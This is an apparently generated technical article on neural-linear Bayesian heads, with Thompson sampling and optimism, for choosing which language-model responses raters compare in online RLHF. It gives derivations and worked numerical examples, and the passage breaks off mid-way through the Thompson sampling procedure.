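# Neural-linear Thompson sampling and optimism for collecting language-model preferences online

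## Choosing which responses to have compared

Neural-linear Thompson sampling and neural-linear optimism are two related methods for choosing which of a language model's responses a person should compare while the model is still learning from such comparisons. Both belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into two parts. First, a reward model turns people's preferences into a score for each response. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more probable and the others less so. The preferences usually come from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one.

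Raters cost money, and each comparison of two responses yields at most one bit of information. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses to any prompt, so it matters a good deal which two the rater sees. A neural-linear method puts a simple Bayesian model on top of the language model's internal representation of each response. The Bayesian model tracks the uncertainty in the reward estimates, and the method uses this uncertainty to pick the pair.

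### The online loop

In online RLHF, collecting preferences and training on them happen together. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a version from Google DeepMind that trains a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. One round runs like this:

1. A prompt arrives. In this system prompts come in batches of 64.
2. The language model samples several responses to the prompt, here 16. These are the candidate set.
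3. A selection rule picks two candidates, and a rater chooses between them. (A larger reward model, which its developers had trained on real human feedback, stood in for the rater in these experiments.)
4. The reward model takes a small training step that makes the observed choices more probable under it.
5. The language model takes a step as well, towards responses that the updated reward model scores highly. The next candidate sets come from this changed model.

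Some systems, such as the one in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), train only the reward model and keep the language model fixed. To answer a prompt, that system sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano and returned the one with the highest estimated reward, so its answer could never be better than the best of those 100.

The selection rule picks one pair of responses for the rater to compare, and even a small set of candidates gives it many pairs to choose from. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

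In offline RLHF, the developers first gather all the comparisons on responses from the starting model, then fit the reward model, then train the language model against it. The data therefore cover only what the starting model tends to write, and the reward estimates can be wrong for the responses the trained model moves towards. A compromise, which Asghari and colleagues call periodic RLHF, repeats the offline procedure from scratch at intervals, in their case every 400 batches (25,600 comparisons). Shorter intervals give better results but require training new models more often.

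An online system must still choose which pair of responses to send for comparison. Passive sampling draws two different responses from the language model and sends them without consulting the reward model. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues described this as the standard practice of RLHF systems. The plain online method that Asghari and colleagues use as a baseline similarly picks two of the 16 candidates at random. The language model's randomness adds some variety. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, acknowledge that passive sampling has helped in experiments, but argue that it wastes comparisons where good responses rarely turn up by chance.

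### Preferences as a contextual dueling bandit

To learn rewards from choices, a system needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $r^*$ is the unknown true reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Raters split evenly between two responses of equal reward, choose the better response 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and choose it 95% of the time when the gap is 3. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them, so comparisons cannot determine absolute quality. Fitting a reward model means finding the function $r$ that makes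 the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently that minimises the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ won and $y^-$ lost.

In learning theory, choosing which pairs to compare is called a dueling bandit problem. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses repeatedly and finds out only about the options it tried. In the dueling version, it tries two options at a time and observes which one won. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context, which the learner sees before choosing. In the paper's running example, web search, the context is a query and the options are rankings of the results. Users' behaviour is a more reliable guide to which of two rankings is better than to how good either one is.

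Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, carried this over to language models. The context at round $t$ is a prompt $x_t$, the actions are the two responses $y_t$ and $y'_t$, and the feedback is the rater's choice. Regret measures how much reward the round gave up:

$$R_t = r^*(x_t, y^*_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r^*(x_t,y_t) + r^*(x_t,y'_t)\big),$$

where $y^*_t$ is the best response to the prompt. If the best response has reward 2 and the learner shows it next to one with reward 1, the regret of that round is 0.5. It falls to zero only when both responses are as good as the best. Summing over all rounds gives the cumulative regret.

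Dudík and colleagues were wary of assuming a single reward behind the choices. A population can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each person in it is consistent, and then no option beats all the others. They proposed aiming instead for a random mixture of policies that wins at least half its duels against any rival. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preference cycles don't occur, and methods that learn one reward function, as the neural-linear ones do, cannot represent them.

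### Low regret or a good final model

A learner can aim to lose little reward while it collects comparisons, or to produce the best model at the end. Liu and colleagues tie each aim to a practical situation. A company that asks its live users to choose between two answers cares about the quality of both, because the users have to read them. A company that pays raters can accept bad responses if the comparisons are informative, because its goal is the best model it can train within its labelling budget.

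The two aims can call for different pairs. Suppose a candidate set contains two safe responses with estimated rewards of 2.0 and 1.9, both known precisely, and an odd one with an estimate of 1.0, give or take 2. Showing the safe pair incurs about 0.05 in regret and gives almost no information. Pairing the best safe response with the odd one incurs about 0.5 if the estimates are right, but it may reveal that the odd response is the best of the three. With paid raters, the second comparison is clearly better. With live users, the choice depends on how long the service will run, since a learner that never tries the odd response may keep losing reward for that whole time.

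Liu and colleagues saw this split in their experiments, where the selection rule that showed the best responses during collection was slower to produce a good final model. They also criticize Dwaracherla and colleagues for using a selection rule designed for low regret but judging it by the quality of the final system.

### Rater noise and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction of 50% can mean two different things. Asghari and colleagues give a prompt that asks whether a remark's sentiment is negative or positive. The remark is that about 20% of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce, celery and melons. One pair of candidate responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Another is "positive" and "Neutral."

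The two responses in the first pair mean the same thing, so every sensible reward function scores them alike and raters choose between them essentially at random. A thousand more labels would leave the split near 50–50, because the uncertainty comes from rater noise. For the second pair, before any labels come in, some plausible reward functions score "positive" higher and others "Neutral.", and a few comparisons would help a lot in showing which functions match what raters want. Uncertainty that more comparisons would reduce is called epistemic.

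A standard identity separates the two. Let $C$ be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability of that choice under one plausible reward function. Then, averaging over all the plausible reward functions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(p(1-p)\big)}_{\text{rater noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}.$$

Suppose every reward function gives $p = 0.5$ for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." The total variance is then 0.25, all of it noise. Suppose also that for "positive" against "Neutral.", half the reward functions give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.09 of it is noise and 0.16 is epistemic. A reward model that reports only its average prediction would give 0.5 for both pairs, so its output would not distinguish them.

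Asghari and colleagues did tell the two pairs above apart, by computing $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ over 100 variants of the reward model. The pairs had the lowest and highest values among the 16 candidates. The variants had not yet trained on any labels. They disagreed because each applied different random starting weights to the language model's representation of each response, so that representation alone was enough to show that "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are nearly the same answer.

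Noise is substantial in practice. Dwaracherla and colleagues built a simulated rater from human preference data. When given the same query twice, it gave the same label about 62% of the time on average, roughly the rate expected when raters split three to one ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$). They attribute most of the inconsistency to differences between raters, since one person would seldom contradict themselves on the same question.

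### How a greedy learner gets stuck

With labels that noisy, early estimates will sometimes be wrong, and a learner that relies on them may never correct them. Suppose three responses A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and B wins the first two comparisons with A. Under Bradley-Terry this happens about one time in seven. The learner now estimates A's reward to be well below B's, say by 1.5. If it is greedy and always compares the two responses with the highest estimates, it compares B with C next. Further comparisons bring the estimated gap between those two towards its true value of 0.5, which leaves C ahead of A. Unless C loses to B unusually often, the learner never compares A again and so never corrects its mistake.

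A real reward model shares what it learns across prompts, so comparisons on other prompts may correct its estimate of A, but this can fail. Dwaracherla and colleagues followed one prompt with two responses. Their simulated rater preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. One of their learners had a single reward estimate per response and mostly chose high-scoring candidates, with a little randomness. After 40,000 queries it still favoured the wrong response. Another learner kept an ensemble of ten small networks and chose pairs using their disagreement. Its average predicted probability that the first response would be preferred also fell below one half at times, but the upper end of its confidence interval stayed above one half, and it eventually favoured the right response. This example illustrates the mechanism, but a single prompt is little evidence of how often it occurs.

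Training the language model online creates another problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that once sparse feedback has made some kind of response look poor, the model quickly stops producing it. Such responses then drop out of the candidate set, and the error can last for many rounds.

Thompson sampling is one of two classic methods for making the learner return to options it is uncertain about. It draws one reward function from the posterior, the distribution over reward functions that remain plausible given the data, and picks the response that is best under that draw. While data are scarce, the draws differ widely, so a response like A is sometimes picked. As comparisons accumulate, the draws become more similar and the choices vary less.

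Optimism adds an uncertainty bonus to each response's estimated reward and picks the response with the highest total, called the upper confidence bound (UCB). If A's estimated reward is 1.5 below B's, but A's bonus is 2 and B's is only 0.2, optimism picks A. The comparison then shrinks A's bonus, whether A wins or loses.

Both remedies carry over to comparisons. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) gives a version of each for neural-network reward estimates and proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Its experiments use synthetic functions and leave language models for later work. Both remedies also have a limitation that *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) describes for bandits in general. They never try an option that has no chance of being the best, even when the result would reveal a lot about other options, so they suit live users better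 than paid raters.

### The neural-linear idea

Thompson sampling needs a posterior to draw from and optimism needs a measure of uncertainty, but nobody can compute an exact posterior over billions of network weights. In a neural-linear method, the language model turns each prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, usually its last-layer embedding, and the reward is a linear function of those features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Only this linear part, called the Bayesian head, has a posterior over its weights $\theta$, while every other weight in the network keeps a single value. Because $\theta$ contains perhaps a few thousand numbers, standard linear algebra can handle the uncertainty. The method does not account for uncertainty about whether the features are the right ones.

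The idea reached bandits from Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best settings of a process that takes a lot of resources to run. In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015) wanted to tune the training of neural networks, where each trial means training another network. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, which needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of trials. They instead trained a small network on the trials so far and replaced its output layer with Bayesian linear regression. Computation then grew linearly with the number of trials and with the cube of the number of features, which they kept to about 50. They cite earlier work that also treated only the last layer in a Bayesian way, by Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2008) and by Lázaro-Gredilla and Figueiras-Vidal (2010).

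Riquelme and colleagues combined this model with Thompson sampling for contextual bandits and called the result Neural Linear. They found it robust and easy to tune compared with more elaborate Bayesian neural networks. They updated the linear regression immediately after each observation, but updated the network's features only after a number of observations had accumulated.

In that work, as in the main model of Snoek and colleagues, each observation is a number, such as a reward or a test error. A rater supplies only a choice, so the exact formulas of linear regression no longer apply. To predict a yes-or-no outcome, whether a setting would be valid, Snoek and colleagues used logistic regression instead and approximated its posterior by a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights. The same method applies to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference $\phi(x,y) -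 \phi(x,y')$ as the input.

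## Turning language-model features into a posterior over rewards

Once the features stop changing, every prompt $x$ and response $y$ has a known vector $\phi(x,y)$ with $d$ entries, and the weights $\theta$ are the only unknown in the reward $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The Bayesian head starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights that are plausible before any rater has answered. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero,

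$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1} I),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero. Under this prior the reward of a response has mean 0 and variance $\|\phi(x,y)\|^2/\lambda$, so the scale of the features matters. An embedding with 4,096 entries of size about 1 has a squared length of about 4,096. With $\lambda = 1$, its reward would have a standard deviation of 64, and the model would start out predicting that raters agree almost perfectly on nearly every pair. Scaling the features to length 1, or raising $\lambda$ to match, avoids this.

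### If raters gave scores

The mathematics is simplest if each rater gives a response a numerical score. Let the score of response $i$ be its reward plus Gaussian noise,

$$R_i = \theta^\top \phi_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2).$$

This is ordinary linear regression. The logarithm of the prior is quadratic in $\theta$, and so is the log-probability of each score. Their sum is therefore quadratic as well, which makes the posterior exactly Gaussian. Its covariance $\Sigma$ and mean $\mu$ are

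$$\Sigma = \Big(\lambda I + \frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,\Sigma \sum_i R_i\,\phi_i.$$

The matrix inside the brackets is the precision, the inverse of the covariance. Each score adds $\phi_i\phi_i^\top/\tau^2$ to it, which reduces the uncertainty along the direction $\phi_i$. The score's value affects only the mean.

These formulas require the noise variance $\tau^2$, which is rarely known. In their bandit experiments, Riquelme and colleagues learn it together with the weights, using a normal-inverse-gamma model. The noise variance gets an inverse-gamma prior with parameters $a_0$ and $b_0$, whose mean is $b_0/(a_0-1)$, and the weights get the prior $\theta \mid \tau^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2\lambda^{-1}I)$. After $n$ scores the posterior has the same form, $\theta \mid \tau^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \tau^2 V)$ and $\tau^2 \sim \mathrm{IG}(a,b)$,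 with

$$V = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = V\sum_i R_i\,\phi_i,$$

$$a = a_0 + \frac{n}{2}, \qquad b = b_0 + \frac12\Big(\sum_i R_i^2 - \mu^\top V^{-1}\mu\Big).$$

The bracket in the formula for $b$ equals the squared error of the fitted weights plus the penalty $\lambda\|\mu\|^2$. Scores that the linear model fits poorly therefore raise the noise estimate. After averaging over the unknown $\tau^2$, the reward of a response follows a Student t distribution with $2a$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian when there is little data.

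Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $a_0 = b_0 = 2$, and ten responses with features $(1, 0)$ receive scores that sum to 11 and whose squares sum to 13. Then the first weight has mean $11/11 = 1$, $a = 7$ and $b = 2 + \tfrac12(13 - 11) = 3$. The expected noise variance falls from 2 to 0.5, and the variance of the first weight falls from 2 to $0.5/11$, about 0.05. The variance of the second weight also falls, from 2 to 0.5, although no score involved the second feature. The prior variance of the weights scales with the noise variance, so a low noise estimate reduces the variance in every direction. Conversely, Riquelme and colleagues note that modelling the noise generally leads to more aggressive exploration at the start.

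### From comparisons to a posterior

The Bradley-Terry model has no separate noise level to learn, because the length of $\theta$ already accounts for how noisy the raters are. Doubling every reward makes the raters' choices more consistent, exactly as halving their noise would.

A comparison of responses $y$ and $y'$ enters the model only through the difference of their features, $z = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the first response won comparison $i$ and 0 if it lost, and let $p_i = \sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$ be the probability that it wins. Up to a constant, the log-posterior is

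$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \big(c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The logistic terms are not quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is not Gaussian, and neither it nor its peak has a closed form. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse this model in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, where $\phi$ is a language model without its last layer and $\theta$ is that layer's weights. They point out that finding the best-fitting weights takes an iterative search that uses all the comparisons.

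The search itself is straightforward. Differentiating once and twice gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (c_i - p_i)\,z_i - \lambda\theta, \qquad -\nabla^2\mathcal{L} = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top.$$

The second matrix is positive definite everywhere, so the log-posterior curves downwards in every direction and has a single maximum, $\hat\theta$. Newton's method finds it by repeatedly multiplying the gradient by the inverse of that matrix and adding the result to the current weights.

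The Laplace approximation then replaces the log-posterior by the quadratic that matches its height and curvature at the peak. The result is a Gaussian, $\theta \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma)$, with precision

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top, \qquad \hat p_i = \sigma(\hat\theta^\top z_i).$$

This has the same form as the regression formula, with $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ in place of $1/\tau^2$. The factor is largest, 0.25, when the two responses have equal estimated rewards. It falls to about 0.20 when the rewards differ by 1 and about 0.05 when they differ by 3, because a rater's choice between responses of very different quality is almost entirely predictable and so provides little information. For a score with noise variance 1, the factor would be 1, so the score would add at least four times as much precision as a comparison with the same vector.

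### A worked example

In an example with two features and the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, so $\lambda = 1$, raters make ten comparisons, all between responses that differ by $z = (1, 0)$, and the first response wins seven of them. Setting the gradient to zero gives $7 - 10\,\sigma(\theta_1) - \theta_1 = 0$ for the first weight and $\theta_2 = 0$ for the second. Starting from zero, Newton's method moves $\theta_1$ to $2/3.5 = 0.571$ and then to 0.583, where it settles. Without the prior, the estimate of $\theta_1$ would be $\log(7/3) = 0.85$.

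At the peak $\hat p = 0.642$ and $\hat p(1-\hat p) = 0.230$. The precision of the first weight is $1 + 10 \times 0.230 = 3.30$, and that of the second is still 1. The approximate posterior therefore has

$$\hat\theta \approx (0.58,\ 0), \qquad \Sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because only one direction is informative, we can check the approximation by numerical integration. The exact posterior of $\theta_1$ has mean 0.61 and variance 0.32. It is slightly skewed to the right, unlike the symmetric Gaussian, but the error is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.56.

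Now let a new prompt arrive with four candidate responses. The reward of each has mean $\hat\theta^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$.

| Candidate | Features | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.58 | 1.14 |

A has the highest estimated reward. C's feature values are half of A's, so its mean and standard deviation are also half of A's. B depends only on the second feature. The ten comparisons gave no information about that feature, so B's reward is as uncertain as it was under the prior. D has the lowest estimate and the greatest uncertainty because it combines an unfavourable amount of the first feature with the untested second feature.

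### Reward differences and preference probabilities

Raters respond to differences in reward, and the uncertainty of a difference depends on the pair. Its mean is $m = \hat\theta^\top z$ and its variance is

$$s^2 = z^\top\Sigma z = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi + \phi'^\top\Sigma\phi' - 2\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi',$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features of the two responses. The last term can matter a great deal. B and D are the two most uncertain candidates in the example, but both contain the second feature in the same amount, so it cancels. Their difference is $(1, 0)$, the direction that raters have already compared ten times, and its standard deviation is only 0.55. The difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 1.14.

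Comparing responses to the same prompt may not reduce all of the uncertainty about each response's reward. If a feature, such as the prompt's topic, has the same value for every response to a prompt, it cancels from the difference between any two of them, so these comparisons don't reduce the variance of its weight. That variance still contributes to the standard deviation of each individual reward.

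To predict a choice, the learner must average the logistic function over the uncertain difference $u \sim \mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$. That integral has no closed form either, but the corresponding integral for the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ does:

$$\int \Phi(\kappa u)\,\mathcal{N}(u \mid m, s^2)\,du = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa m}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2 s^2}}\right).$$

The functions $\sigma(u)$ and $\Phi(\kappa u)$ have similar shapes, and their slopes at zero are equal when $\kappa/\sqrt{2\pi} = 1/4$, which means $\kappa^2 = \pi/8$. Replacing the logistic function by $\Phi$, doing the integral and switching back gives

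$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, \text{data}) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Uncertainty moves the prediction towards one half. For A against D, the mean difference is 1.17 and the variance is 2.21. The mean alone would give A a 76% chance of winning, while the formula gives 70%, in agreement with numerical integration. A against B and B against D both have a mean difference of 0.58, and their predictions are 62% and 63%, although the variance is more than four times as large for A against B. As with the two sentiment pairs earlier, the average prediction barely reflects the difference in variance, so the rules for choosing a pair use $\hat\theta$ and $\Sigma$ directly.

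### Adding one comparison

An online learner has to revise this posterior after every batch of labels, and inverting a $d \times d$ matrix each time takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. A single comparison changes the precision by only one term, $h\,zz^\top$ with $h = p(1-p)$. For a change of this kind, which mathematicians call rank-one, the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new covariance directly from the old one:

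$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma - \frac{h\,(\Sigma z)(\Sigma z)^\top}{1 + h\,z^\top\Sigma z}.$$

One Newton step then revises the weights:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \Sigma_{\text{new}}\,(c - p)\,z = \hat\theta + \frac{(c-p)\,\Sigma z}{1 + h\,z^\top\Sigma z}.$$

The weights move further when the outcome was a surprise (a large $c - p$) and when the posterior was uncertain along $z$.

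Suppose the learner in the example sends A and B to a rater, who prefers B. Here $z = (1,-1)$, $p = 0.642$ and $z^\top\Sigma z = 1.30$. The weights move from $(0.58, 0)$ to $(0.43, 0.49)$, which puts B's estimate slightly above A's. Most of the change is in the second weight, which was less certain. Its variance falls from 1 to 0.82, while the variance of the first weight falls only from 0.30 to 0.29. The covariance between the weights rises from 0 to 0.05 because the comparison gives information only about their difference. Running Newton's method to convergence on all eleven comparisons gives weights of $(0.44, 0.49)$, so in this case one step is nearly as good as a full refit.

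Most of the computation in an update goes into the product $\Sigma z$ and the subtraction of a $d \times d$ matrix, each of which takes on the order of $d^2$ operations. For $d = 4{,}096$, $d^2$ is about 17 million and $d^3$ about 69 billion. The matrix takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per number. Computing the variances of $N$ candidates takes about $Nd^2$ operations, and the same products give the covariances between candidates with little extra work. With 100 candidates, the learner can therefore compute the variances of all 4,950 differences with little more computation than the 100 individual variances require. Keeping only the diagonal of $\Sigma$ reduces an update to about $d$ operations, but it discards every covariance between weights.

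With numerical scores, the rank-one update reproduces the full regression exactly. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (Xiang, Xu and Lu, 2025) uses this update for a linear head on a fine-tuned language model, which helps search a large set for the best option, such as the molecule with the best measured property. Between rounds of fine-tuning, each new measurement changes only the head's mean and covariance. If the candidates come from a fixed pool, the system can also compute their features once and store them. A preference learner gains less from storage because it samples new responses for every prompt and must run the language model on each one.

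The rank-one update is only approximate for comparisons. The factor $p(1-p)$ of each old comparison depends on the weights, so a full Laplace approximation would recompute all the factors whenever the weights change. The update leaves them at their old values. It also takes a single step towards the posterior's new peak instead of iterating until it gets there.

### One pass through the comparisons

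*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, by Li and colleagues, shows that an update of this kind can have guarantees nearly as good as those of full refitting, or better. They estimate that refitting after each of $T$ comparisons takes computing time that grows as $T^2\log T$, because every refit goes through all the earlier data again. Their method uses each comparison once and then discards it, so its computing time grows in proportion to $T$ and its memory use stays constant.

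Their update comes from online mirror descent, a general method for learning from one observation at a time. It minimises a linear approximation of the newest comparison's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current weights. The penalty is strongest in directions that earlier comparisons have covered well. With a step size of 1 and without the projection that keeps $\theta$ within a fixed distance of the origin, this is the Newton step above, except that the method records the comparison's factor $p(1-p)$ after moving the weights, at the new estimate instead of the old one.

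Discarding the data makes the result depend on the order in which comparisons arrive. If a loss follows every two wins in the worked example's ten comparisons, this simplified version gives the first weight a mean of 0.58 and a variance of 0.30, the same as the Laplace approximation. If all seven wins come first, the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.33. The two means differ by much less than the posterior's standard deviation.

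Li and colleagues prove a confidence region for the true weights: with high probability, they lie within an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid's shape comes from the same precision matrix as in the Laplace approximation, but the proof needs no prior. Earlier analyses used the plain sum of $zz^\top$, without the factors $p(1-p)$, and had to allow for the least informative comparison possible. If reward differences can be as large as 3, that comparison has $1/(p(1-p)) = 22$, and using the weighted matrix tightens the guarantee by the square root of that number, a factor of about 4.7.

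The constants in the proof are far from practical values. With 4,096 features, and with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the first version of the paper requires a $\lambda$ of about 1.1 million. Each comparison then adds at most 1 to the precision in any direction, so the data could not outweigh the prior until after more than a million comparisons. The theory supports the form of the update and the shape of the uncertainty, but the prior's strength still has to be tuned.

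One-pass updates were about three times faster than refitting in an experiment by Li and colleagues, which used the 4,096 last-layer features of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method picked 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. When pairs were chosen by their uncertainty, one-pass training took 1,489 seconds and reached 70.4% accuracy on held-out preferences, while refitting took 4,982 seconds and reached 69.8%. With randomly chosen pairs, accuracy was 69.0% for one-pass updates and 69.5% for refitting. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the experiment mainly shows that one-pass updates save time with little or no loss of accuracy. The implementation also avoided storing the $d \times d$ matrix by using an iterative method to approximate its effect on vectors.

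### Kalman filtering in a subspace

The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, gives a similar update through a different derivation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies an extended Kalman filter, the version for nonlinear measurements, to the weights of a reward model. Each rater's choice is a noisy measurement of the weights. The filter first adds a small amount to the covariance, to allow for weights that drift over time. It then treats the predicted probability $p$ as locally linear in the weights and the label as that probability plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance $v$.

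For a linear head, this adds $(p(1-p))^2/v$ times $zz^\top$ to the precision. If $v$ equals $p(1-p)$, the actual variance of a yes-or-no label, the coefficient reduces to $p(1-p)$, and without the drift the filter becomes the rank-one update. Zhou and Biyik always set $v$ to 0.07. That suits their simulated raters, who mislabel roughly 5% to 15% of pairs, since a label that is wrong 7.6% of the time has a variance of 0.07. The labels from the human-like rater in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments were closer to a three-to-one split, which has a variance of 0.19. On the ten comparisons of the worked example, a filter with $v = 0.07$, a prior variance of 1 and no drift ends with a mean of 0.86 and a variance of 0.14, against exact values of 0.61 and 0.32. This filter would be overconfident with raters as noisy as the human-like one. Zhou and Biyik found their method sensitive to all of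 its noise settings.

The filter's advantage is that it can be applied to every layer of the network, not just the last. Zhou and Biyik write the network's weights as a fixed starting point plus $A u$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $u$ has only 200 entries. They keep a Gaussian posterior over $u$. To find $A$, they train the network briefly on eight comparisons, record the weights along the way and take the main directions in which the weights varied. Random directions also work if there are enough of them. The reward isn't linear in $u$, so the filter uses a linear approximation, with the difference between the gradients of the two rewards in place of $z$. It repeats the approximation five times for each label.

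Tests of the filter used 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and moving a pen with a robotic hand, with small networks and 60 comparisons after the initial eight. Learning took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation and 780 for a method that samples the last layer's weights. Much of that gap arose because the competing methods retrained on all earlier labels after each new one. The filter predicted preferences better than the Laplace approximation and about as well as last-layer sampling. Choosing comparisons actively was significantly better than choosing them at random for both competing methods, but not for the filter.

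None of these tasks involved a language model, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as a language model. Memory is one obstacle, because $A$ would have 1.8 trillion entries for a model with nine billion weights and 200 directions. Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from many human annotators with differing preferences, and no method predicted those well. A single Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot represent two groups of raters who want different things. A Bayesian head with a Laplace posterior has the same limitation.

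### Variational last layers

The methods so far compute the covariance from curvature, but *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) trains it by gradient descent. The method gives the last layer a Gaussian $q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, S)$ and adjusts $\mu$ and $S$ to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the data. The bound is the average fit to the data under $q$, minus a penalty for moving $q$ away from the prior. Training can also update the features or leave them frozen. The computation per example grows as $d^2$, or as $d$ with a diagonal covariance, and training uses small batches and needs no matrix inversion.

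For numerical scores, the best $q$ is the exact regression posterior, which makes the bound tight. The bound is not tight for classification, because Harrison and colleagues replace the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average to avoid sampling. They mention that tighter bounds exist for logistic regression but use the looser one for simplicity.

The same step carries over to comparisons. If the reward difference between winner and loser has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ under $q$, its expected loss satisfies

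$$\mathbb{E}_q\big(\log(1+e^{-u})\big) \le \log\big(1+e^{-m+s^2/2}\big), \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(m, s^2).$$

The right-hand side penalises variance more heavily than the true loss does, so training shrinks $S$ too far. In the worked example, minimising the right-hand side plus the penalty for departing from the prior gives the first weight the correct mean, 0.61, but a variance of 0.18 instead of 0.32. A learner that explores according to its uncertainty would then explore too little. Riquelme and colleagues mention that variational methods in general are commonly criticised for underestimating uncertainty.

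Neither approach is consistently better calibrated. Harrison and colleagues compared their variational layer with a last-layer Laplace approximation on two image-classification benchmarks, measuring the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The Laplace version had the smaller gap on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes (0.010 against 0.022), but the variational layer did much better on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred (0.040 against 0.210). They also trained layers on frozen features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With small training sets, the variational layers gave clearly better probabilities than an ordinary small network on the same features. This is their closest experiment to reward modelling, but each review was labelled individually and the training data did not depend on the model's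 uncertainty.

A variational head is convenient when the system already trains by gradient descent, and software makes it easy to add. *probly* (2026), a paper on a library for uncertainty estimation, describes the classification version as essentially Bayesian logistic regression on learned features. Its experiments use a full covariance matrix on smaller problems and a diagonal one on ImageNet, a large image dataset. But for a preference learner with a few thousand fixed features, the Laplace posterior with rank-one updates is already practical to compute, and its width comes from the curvature of the loss on the data rather than from a loose bound.

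*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that a linear last layer cannot properly forecast uncertainty when data are sparse. The worked example shows that this is only partly right, since B's reward keeps its full prior uncertainty because no comparison has involved the second feature. But if two responses have identical features yet differ in a way that matters to raters, then $z = 0$ and the head assigns zero variance to their reward difference, however few comparisons it was fitted to.

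## Selecting response pairs by Thompson sampling

Once the head has a Gaussian posterior over its weights, Thompson sampling takes only a few lines of code. The usual version for comparisons is double Thompson sampling, which chooses the two responses with two separate draws. For one prompt it runs like this:

1. Sample $N$ responses from the language model and compute their features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$.
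2. Draw a weight vector $w$ from $\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma)$.
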